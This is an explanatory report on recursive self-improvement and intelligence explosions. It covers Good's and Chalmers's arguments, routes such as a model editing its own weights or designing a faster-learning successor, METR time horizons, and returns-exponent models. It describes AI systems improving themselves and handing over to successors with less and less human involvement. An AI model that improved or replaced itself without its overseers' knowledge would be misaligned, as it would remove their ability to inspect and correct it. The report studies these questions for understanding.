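# How AI could rise step by step beyond human level through self-improvement and faster-learning successors

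## What it means for AI to improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps make still better AI. An AI can do this by changing itself or by building a new system. The system that does the improving is the predecessor, and the new system that results is the successor. If each round speeds up the next, so that capability rises faster and faster, the process becomes an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, because the gains may come at a steady pace or shrink from round to round until they hardly matter.

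Usage of the term varies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to the whole range from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses it only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic's statement that "We are not there yet" and Ord's list of small examples going back to 2016 can therefore both be right. The wider usage is more practical because it treats the amount of human involvement as something to measure.

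The word "self" is also unclear. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what it refers to, which is a fair question because in most current practice one model helps a company build a different model. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the word in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, without implying anything about identity or selfhood.

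### How developers make a model, and what AI could improve

Today's leading models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network produces gibberish.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and predicts what comes next at each point. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is not yet good at completing tasks. The second stage, reinforcement learning, helps with this. The model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing software bugs, a grader scores the attempts, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers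 then usually freeze the weights and release the model inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

All of this uses compute, the computing power available for training, running or experimenting with AI. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Over the same period, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Most of that reduction came from many small changes that add up, and rather little from famous breakthroughs. One can imagine handing this kind of incremental work to a machine.

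An AI could in principle improve nearly every part of this, though some parts more easily than others. The harness is ordinary code and text, so a model that can program can rewrite it. The training software is also code, including the optimiser and the architecture, which is the plan of how the network's parts connect. Ord mentions a 2022 AI system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. AI also helps engineers design chips, but factories still have to make them, and better software can speed up manufacturing only to a limited extent.

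AI can also improve AI by producing training data. A model can often do better on a problem when it spends extra compute, by reasoning at length or trying many answers, and developers can train the next model on those better answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, reached superhuman play in chess and Go by repeatedly searching for good moves and training on what it found, which improved the next search. However, Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naive repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau or even a decline.

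Whether AI succeeds in improving AI depends largely on how well the results can be evaluated. Success is obvious in chess but not in open-ended research, and without a way to distinguish better systems from worse ones, an improvement loop will stall or move in the wrong direction. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. They regard it as unsolved and as one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

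They also compare these parts to human evolution. Changes to code and blueprints resemble genetic change. Tools, proofs and notes that one system leaves for others to reuse resemble culture, and a group of AI systems that divides up its labour resembles a society with specialised trades. Humans owe most of their recent progress to culture and specialisation, because genes change slowly. An AI system's code and blueprints can be rewritten quickly, so redesign might matter far more for AI than genetic change has for people since *Homo sapiens* first appeared. They consider it unclear how much the division of labour will matter for AI.

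### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, put forward the basic argument in 1965 and published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The argument starts with a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than any person and could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord writes the implicit chain as AI₁ creating AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on, each more capable than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

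Much of this is hard to dispute, because Good built it into his definition. If a machine beats everybody at everything intellectual, it beats everybody at designing machines. The argument is weaker after that, because being a better designer than any human does not guarantee that the next design is much better or that it arrives soon. Suppose AI₂ improves on AI₁ by half, AI₃ on AI₂ by a tenth, and AI₄ on AI₃ by a hundredth. If gains keep shrinking this way, each machine still designs a better one, but there is no explosion. When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumed that successive improvements would not become too hard, and his argument as it stands does not support that assumption.

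In another respect, Good asked for more than he needed, because a system can speed up research without surpassing the best human researcher. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI no better than people at AI research could still accelerate it, because a company can run a great many copies at high speed. Those copies would still have to wait for the results of large experiments, which limits the speed-up.

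The economist Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, raised a different objection, based on an analogy to cities. Nobody expects a team of planners to discover a super-theory of cities and build one that is suddenly vastly better than all others, because making a city work is mostly a matter of getting lots of details right. He argued that minds are also complex structures whose parts depend on one another, and that they too improve gradually. The record of algorithmic progress described above fits his picture rather well. But Anthropic starts from nearly the same observation, that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and infers that AI can automate most of this work. Hanson's analogy is a good reason to doubt that a single brilliant redesign will produce a sudden leap, but a much weaker reason to doubt rapid improvement,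 since many small steps may still add up fast if they come quickly.

### Getting better at tasks and getting better at improving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", tried to explain what is special about the loop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he asks the reader to imagine a sophisticated AI with two assignments.

The AI's first assignment is to write a chess program. It uses its knowledge of chess, its general knowledge of how to solve programming problems, and the underlying algorithms that do its thinking. When the program is finished, the AI itself is much as it was before.

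An AI might be asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If it uses such an algorithm itself, it can install any improvement it finds in its own code. It then approaches every later problem with a better memory, including the problem of what to improve next. In Yudkowsky's terms, the process that shaped the AI's thinking and the task it is working on have become the same thing. For humans, these have always been separate. Natural selection built the brain, and people used the brain to invent science, but they did not use science to rewire the brain.

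An AI that changes itself starts a self-improvement loop only if the changes make it better at finding further improvements. An optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, can process its own code, but it gets only one boost in speed, because running faster does not help it find new speed-ups. The entry on recursive self-improvement at the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, distinguishes between a system that makes a series of improvements to itself and one that improves its ability to make improvements, so that each step yields more than the one before. The entry says "exponentially" more, which is too strong as a general rule. Yudkowsky thought that a loop of this kind could come to almost nothing, and that it "should either flatline or blow up", with very little room in between. Whether he is right depends on how returns change as capability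 grows.

Critics replied that self-improving AI would be nothing new, because humanity has been improving its own ability to improve for millennia through farming, writing and science. Yudkowsky answered that inventing science and rewriting one's own cognitive machinery are different enough to need separate names before anyone argues about how similar their effects would be. Hanson objected that one can describe almost anything new as unprecedented or familiar, depending on which abstractions one picks, and that the issue is which abstractions are most relevant.

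For present-day models, the distinction between getting better at a task and getting better at building AI is real but blurrier than the chess example suggests. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at a large part of the work of building its successor, whereas one that gets better at chess improves only at chess. This is one reason people who follow the subject pay so much attention to code.

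### Three routes

There are, broadly, three ways in which an AI could bring about a more capable AI.

*A system can edit itself*, changing its harness, its stored notes or its weights. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that, in November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some graded maths answers and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had not seen. This is still far from a self-improvement loop, because each session started from the original weights and no edit built on an earlier one. The work has not been peer reviewed, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.

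*A system helps to train the next model.* The existing model stays the same, and the improvement appears in its successor. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code of this kind is used to make later versions of Claude. The figure is the company's own, and the amount of code is only a rough measure of progress, but it clearly shows that AI is already helping to build its successors.

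*A system designs a successor that starts weaker but learns faster.* This report uses the term "faster-learning successor" for a new system that starts out less capable than its predecessor but improves faster and overtakes it. In an invented example, the predecessor scores 100 and gains 1 point a month, while the successor starts at 40 and gains 7 points a month. Both reach 110 after ten months, which is the crossing point, and the successor leads from then on.

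The nearest thing to a working example is research in which AI searches for better learning procedures. Ord cites 2016 work by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. A new network trained with a better optimiser starts with no knowledge, but it may learn more per unit of compute than an older network did. Genewein and colleagues describe the search for better update rules and architectures as a part of current research that could raise the rate of capability gain per unit of compute. Such work supplies a component of this route, but it does not show an AI designing a complete successor that then overtakes it.

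Every model trained from scratch begins below its predecessor, since its weights begin as random numbers, so the difference between a faster-learning successor and an ordinary new model is a matter of degree. The faster-learning successor overtakes its predecessor because it learns better, while an ordinary new model may do so simply because its makers used more compute to train it.

Real development mixes all three. A model that writes itself a software tool while working and keeps it in its harness has edited itself. If the developer later trains a new model on records of that tool in use, the tool has also helped to build a successor, and if the new model has an architecture that an AI proposed, it may learn faster as well. Some experiments don't fit neatly into any one route. The Rio Times also describes a project at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, altered 0.016% of the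 weights of a small model and raised its score on a standard maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The method is direct editing of weights, but the model that did the editing was not the one that improved. Sorting by route is still useful because a change to a running system and a fresh training run give people different opportunities to examine the result before it is put to use.

### Assistance and autonomy

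Each route can run with a lot of human involvement or with none. At one end, researchers use AI as a tool. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. At the other end, AI decides what to try, runs the experiments, judges the results, trains the successor and hands over to it.

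The leading companies are somewhere in the wide range between the two. Anthropic divides model development into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training runs, and research, such as deciding which experiments to run and what their results mean. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, which ABC News explained as being able to complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction. Elon Musk had said in March that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, but that the process was not yet fully automated.

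Some AI systems already do more than assist researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. As of late 2026, the public evidence shows AI assisting researchers and carrying out a whole research project within limits that people set. No developer has shown a system that can handle the whole process on its own, from choosing the research to producing a successor that can do the same.

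People disagree about how much it matters that AI lacks the judgement to choose the right problem. A sceptic can say that this choice is the most important part of research, and that a machine without such judgement is only a capable assistant. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this judgement, but replies that such an assistant could still bring compounding acceleration, since each researcher would direct far more work than before. The claim that assistance already speeds up research has some outside support. Salvaggio relates that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that a recent year of the company's progress would earlier have taken two. But faster research under human direction is compatible with both views, because people still choose the problems and the sceptic's point is about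 what happens when they no longer do.

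## What "twice human level" can mean

A forecast that some system will reach twice human level doesn't specify which human is the baseline or what is doubled. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI at roughly the median person on most cognitive tasks. For them, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in about a tenth of the time. Good's machine only had to outperform every individual person. These definitions differ so much that two authors can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

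### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms a mind beyond human level could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

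Speed is the easiest of these to express as a multiple of human level, because time has units. A system twice as fast as a person does the same work in half the time. By that standard, AI has already passed twice human level on much of the work it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its measurements, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully.

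Copies are as easy to count as speed is to measure, but adding copies does not increase capability the way adding speed does. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if hardware, spending and algorithms kept improving for another decade at the pace of the last one, developers could run more AI instances than there are people on Earth for each instance they can run today. Those instances would not amount to a mind billions of times cleverer than a person, because some work is hard to divide among them. METR, for example, treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a true thousand-hour task can't be divided into independent pieces.

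Groups also have to spend effort on organising themselves. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that a collective may outperform its members and still need more total work than a single system with their combined resources. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, approximates this loss by setting the speed-up from extra coders at roughly the square root of their number. A hundred times as many coders would then finish about ten times as fast, and doubling every coder's speed would help about as much as quadrupling their number. The square-root relationship is a property of the model, and nobody has measured it in a real laboratory of AI coders.

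When most people imagine a machine smarter than any human, they are probably thinking of the quality of its thinking, which has no obvious unit. If a physicist sees in a minute what a colleague would never see, speed alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Counting tasks, costs and examples

Counting the tasks a system can do does not solve the problem. For one of its milestones, the AI Futures Project asks whether an AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A share like this can track progress up to human level but not beyond it, because it cannot exceed 100%. Even below human level, a rise from 40% to 80% doubles the share but may mean only that the second batch of jobs was easy.

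Even on a single task, the ratio between AI and human performance can depend on the size of the job. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a cost comparison on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run and worked out the budget at which each model would achieve the same improvement as people. These break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. Below that amount, money spent on the model buys more improvement than money spent on people, and above it, less. The same model could therefore be worth two researchers on a small job and half a researcher on a large one.

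Another approach looks at how a system acquires its abilities. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of capabilities efficiently. This view measures capability per unit of input, such as training data, compute or built-in knowledge. Suppose two systems play a new game equally well, one after ten hours of practice and the other after a thousand. A test of playing skill would give them the same score, but the first is a hundred times more sample-efficient, meaning it learns more from the same amount of experience. This ratio is attractive because it has real units, and it is the basis for tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts systems into unfamiliar environments. But each kind of input has its own ratio, so a system could need far less data than a person and far more energy.

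### Distance in human gaps

The AI Futures Project has made the most explicit attempt to define "twice" for quality. In its December 2025 wording, the gap between an artificial superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This puts the system three such gaps above the median professional, but it does not mean the system has twice the ability of the best human.

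The project spells out how to measure such a gap for a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. One imagines drawing endlessly many researchers from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths, and finds the percentile at which the AI would fall. One then converts the percentile into standard deviations from the median, using the bell curve. If *s* is the result, the condition is

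*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × (*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)).

Suppose the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. The AI would then have to be nine standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach if ability follows a bell curve. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so nobody can check whether the curve holds that far out.

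For general superintelligence, the project also adjusts the baseline. It defines the "median professional" as the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job. Without that adjustment, the bar would depend on how large and how selective each profession is.

This definition is more careful than most, and it usefully specifies which humans are used for comparison. But it measures how rare a person of that ability would be, not how much more that person would get done.

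### Ranking and measuring

People might agree on how to rank all AI systems by intelligence and still not know how far apart the systems are. Ord considers this a separate problem from what intelligence is, and one that gets much less attention. He illustrates it with chess.

Chess Elo ratings are based on a simpler quantity, a strength assigned to each player so that the ratio of two strengths gives the odds of one player beating the other. If one player has ten times the strength of another, the odds are ten to one. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted by constants for convenience. On the usual scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength.

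A chess program whose rating climbs from 2000 to 2400 to 2800 in equal periods is improving linearly by rating and exponentially by strength, which goes from 1 to 10 to 100. "Twice as good" also depends on the measure. A program with twice the strength of a 2800 player would have a rating of about 2920, while one with twice the rating, 5600, would beat that player with odds of ten million to one.

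The same ambiguity affects a system that goes from two to three to four times human level. Each step adds the same amount, one human's worth of whatever the scale measures. In percentage terms the steps shrink, because three is 50% more than two but four is only 33% more than three. A second 50% gain would have reached 4.5. But if the levels are logarithms, as Elo ratings are, and each extra level stands for a tenfold gain in some underlying strength, then two, three and four stand for 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and growth in that strength is exponential. Anyone who wants to know whether self-improvement is speeding up has to choose a scale first.

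### Level and pace

Some of the multiples in this debate measure the pace of progress rather than the level of capability. A progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capability advances with AI help than without it. (The AI Futures Project used this term in earlier work and now calls it AI R&D uplift.) With a multiplier of 2, a year's worth of progress takes six months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated a factor of 1.9 at Anthropic, which also measures pace.

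A system could provide a multiplier of 2 without being twice as capable as a person, or even as capable as one. A fast coding assistant under human direction might be enough. But a system well above human level would hardly speed up a project limited by slow experiments.

### Two yardsticks in use

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. AI systems soon reach the top score on any one test, and scores on the next test are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by rating each task by how long it takes a human expert, which puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of eight hours on the same scale.

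METR has AI agents attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs per task. It then fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long a task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended. A model doesn't necessarily complete every task of that length half the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

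The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023. But METR is running out of tasks long enough to test newer models. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, at around 16 hours, it warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks.

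Critics mostly object to what people infer from the measurements. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work and that the tasks cover only software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says that Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was about four hours. Using data from inside the AI companies, he also finds that horizons on real work at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

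Some of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR's timings come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even after adjusting for the full tenfold difference, a factor of three or four remains, most likely because real work is messy.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is broader. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using the overlaps between tests to place models that did not all take the same ones. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167, against 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. How large that improvement looks depends heavily on the scale. Naam reports that, among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponded to about five points on the index. By that rule of thumb, the 17 points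 between GPT-5 and Astra are an 11% rise in the index score but a more than tenfold rise in the time horizon.

Neither measure has a point that marks human level. The index places models relative to one another. The time horizon is measured in human hours, but these describe how long the tasks take and don't give a person a fixed place on the scale. A model whose horizon goes from eight hours to sixteen can handle tasks twice as long, but that does not make it twice as capable as it was before or as any person.

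### What survives a change of scale

Ord shows that one kind of claim about runaway improvement is fairly safe from changes of scale. Growth is singular if a quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date. If a measure grows this way, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. A claim of singular growth therefore holds on both scales, and on any other pair of measures where unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other.

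Weaker claims are less robust, because growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another. For example, capability that rises as *e* to the power *t*² eventually overtakes every exponential, but its logarithm rises only as *t*², which is slower than exponential. With ordinary exponential growth, the logarithm rises in a straight line and does not accelerate. This is a difficulty for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which depends on acceleration.

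Many recent models avoid the difficulty by measuring efficiency in a definite unit, such as the compute an AI needs to do a fixed amount of research. But as Ord observes, such a model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. Even with unlimited compute, current kinds of AI might still be weak at tasks where there is no clear way to score the output.

A measure can also go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a machine makes a mistake every hundred hours, then every ten thousand, and then never. Its average time between failures is now infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

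He thinks the METR time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, at any length. The system might still lack creativity or sample efficiency, or be incapable of continual learning (learning after release). Other systems could still surpass it on harder computer problems, or solve them with far less compute. The AI Futures Project expects the horizon to become infinite eventually, for a reason that fits Ord's point. If the horizon is the task length above which hiring a human is the better choice, it becomes infinite as soon as AI is the better choice at every length, and a narrow lead in coding would be enough for that.

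### A hundred times faster and no more insightful

A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a competent researcher and has exactly the same insight would get through a forty-year career in under five months. Its speed would be a hundred times human level, but the quality of its thinking would still be at human level. So would its sample efficiency, because it would need as many examples as the researcher to learn something new. It could do the same share of tasks as the researcher, plus those with deadlines too short for a person.

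The fast system would not meet the bar that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work, while the system does 100 years of work in a tenth of that time. The gap is smaller if large groups waste as much effort as the square-root rule implies, but the experts would still achieve what one person could in 1,000 years, ten times as much as the system.

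Its effect on the pace of research could be even smaller. If a project takes fifty days of thinking and fifty days of waiting for experiments, a system that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in half a day and the whole project in 50.5 days, about half the original time.

Sunehag distinguishes between grasp and grind. Grasp is the performance a system can reach with a given amount of work and outside information. Grind is success through a great deal of work despite low grasp. A chess novice may need long calculation to understand a position that an expert understands almost at once. The fast system has the same grasp as the researcher and a hundred times the capacity for grind.

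Grind can achieve a lot. Sunehag describes OpenAI's report that roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, their combined running time was about a century. The mathematician Terence Tao had argued shortly before that a solution obtained this way, with the process hidden, would add almost nothing to mathematics, because the purpose of such problems is to develop understanding. Sunehag answers that it depends on whether the proof gives people ideas they can reuse, which can't be judged from the amount of computation.

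The same test applies to the fast system itself. Saved results, better methods and further training can all reduce the work that later problems take, and when they do, the system's long work has improved its understanding. A researcher who remembered a century of study would have more insight than a beginner. The system stays "no more insightful" only if it cannot keep what it learns. With frozen weights and no useful notes, it would start each new problem with the same understanding as the last, however many centuries of thinking it had already done.

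## Does each gain make the next one easier?

Good assumed without argument that each improvement would leave the next one within reach. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) split the case for an intelligence explosion into separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as the average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

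For the first step, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. John Lucas and Roger Penrose objected that human minds can do things no algorithm can. Chalmers replies that an artificial system doesn't have to be an ordinary computer and could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. John Searle argued that a program might behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

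The second step depends on whether the method people use to create AI is easy to extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Copying a brain in software has a similar limit, because once the copy is accurate, more accuracy adds nothing. Machine learning is easier to extend because its users can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer. An opponent could say that human intelligence happens to be at an upper limit, or that people can't build anything smarter than themselves. Chalmers finds neither objection very plausible, though he admits that he can't rule them out.

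The argument depends most on its third step. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by some margin. If it can build a system that beats it by the same margin, and each successor can do the same, the series eventually reaches AI++. Chalmers suggests treating the margin as a ratio, so that repeated steps are sure to produce a large gain. For instance, a hundred steps of 5% each multiply the starting level by about 130.

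The chain continues only if a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and says that attacking it is perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. The thesis would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, if more intelligent systems were not better designers, or if returns diminished. For example, if a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

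He also shows that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability. Other traits then rise to the extent that they correlate with it. Scientific ability might rise this way, but wisdom or happiness might not.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers excludes defeaters because his argument is about what the systems could do. He doesn't claim that defeaters are unlikely. He concedes that scarce resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. If a shortage of compute counts as a defeater, the argument still holds but has little bearing on a world in which compute is short.

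### Diminishing returns and surroundings

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easiest fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help with this, because the problem gets harder no matter who works on it.

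Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is Alan Turing. Chalmers says that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet found the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

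But research can get harder and still speed up. One of Thorstad's own examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept the doublings going only by spending far more on research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has halved the price of computing five to seven times, though they think this may be somewhat high. If cheaper chips had meant proportionately more chip researchers, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

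The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that sharply falling research productivity seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth. It also cites the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who answer that growth can still accelerate if returns diminish slowly enough. Thorstad himself observes that many arguments for an explosion already assume diminishing returns, so the disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish.

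He also objects that huge increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a steady rise in chess rating means exponential growth in playing strength.

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in learning, objects that intelligence depends on its surroundings as much as on the brain, since people solve hard problems with the help of language, tools and other people's knowledge. A cleverer mind in the same surroundings might therefore not get much further. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, count him among the critics who think that such constraints or diminishing returns would prevent a runaway process. Chalmers can accept much of this, because he lists a more sophisticated environment as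 one way of raising intelligence. The objection is strong against a program that rewrites itself in isolation but weaker against an AI company, where software, tools and stored results improve along with the models, though chips and experiments may not keep up.

### The returns exponent

The steepness of returns can be written as a single number. Let *A* be capability on some chosen scale, and let the speed of improvement depend on it like this:

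d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

The left side is the speed at which capability rises, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* is the returns exponent. At *r* = 0, capability has no effect on speed. At *r* = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and at *r* = 2, four times as fast. At *r* = −1, a system twice as capable improves half as fast, because the work gets harder more quickly than the system gets better at it.

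The time needed to get from one level to another is the integral of 1/(*kA*^*r*) between them. In units of 1/*k*, rounded, the times are:

| *r* | From 2 to 3 | From 3 to 4 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 24 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

In the row for 0.5, growth slows in percentage terms, because doubling from 4 to 8 takes longer than doubling from 2 to 4. This could be mistaken for the start of an explosion, since the step from 3 to 4 is quicker than the step from 2 to 3. Steps of equal size get quicker whenever *r* is above 0, but doublings get quicker only when *r* is above 1, which is the condition most models of an intelligence explosion use.

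If every generation takes equally long, Chalmers's proportionality thesis gives *r* = 1, because capability grows by the same percentage each time. This is ordinary exponential growth, which can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years. With *r* = 2, a system at level 2 would reach every finite level within half a unit of time. Ord distinguishes growth that is merely fast from growth that becomes infinite on paper, which happens only when *r* is above 1.

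The exponent *r* depends somewhat on the scale. Measuring *A*² instead of *A* changes *r* but keeps it on the same side of 1, but a logarithmic scale is more disruptive. Chalmers accepts that this kind of rescaling could make his own argument fail, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence.

### Jones's model of research

To get from the behaviour of research to a value for *r*, most authors start with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the form used by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is

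d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

where *A* is now the level of AI technology, *R* is the amount of research and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as much research brings progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as much research, as in the square-root rule that the AI Futures Project applies to coders. The exponent *β* says how quickly ideas get harder to find.

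With a fixed number of human researchers, *R* does not change, and the returns exponent is 1 − *β*. Because *β* is positive, the exponent is always below 1, so percentage growth slows. Companies have so far made up for this by hiring. After the release of ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year.

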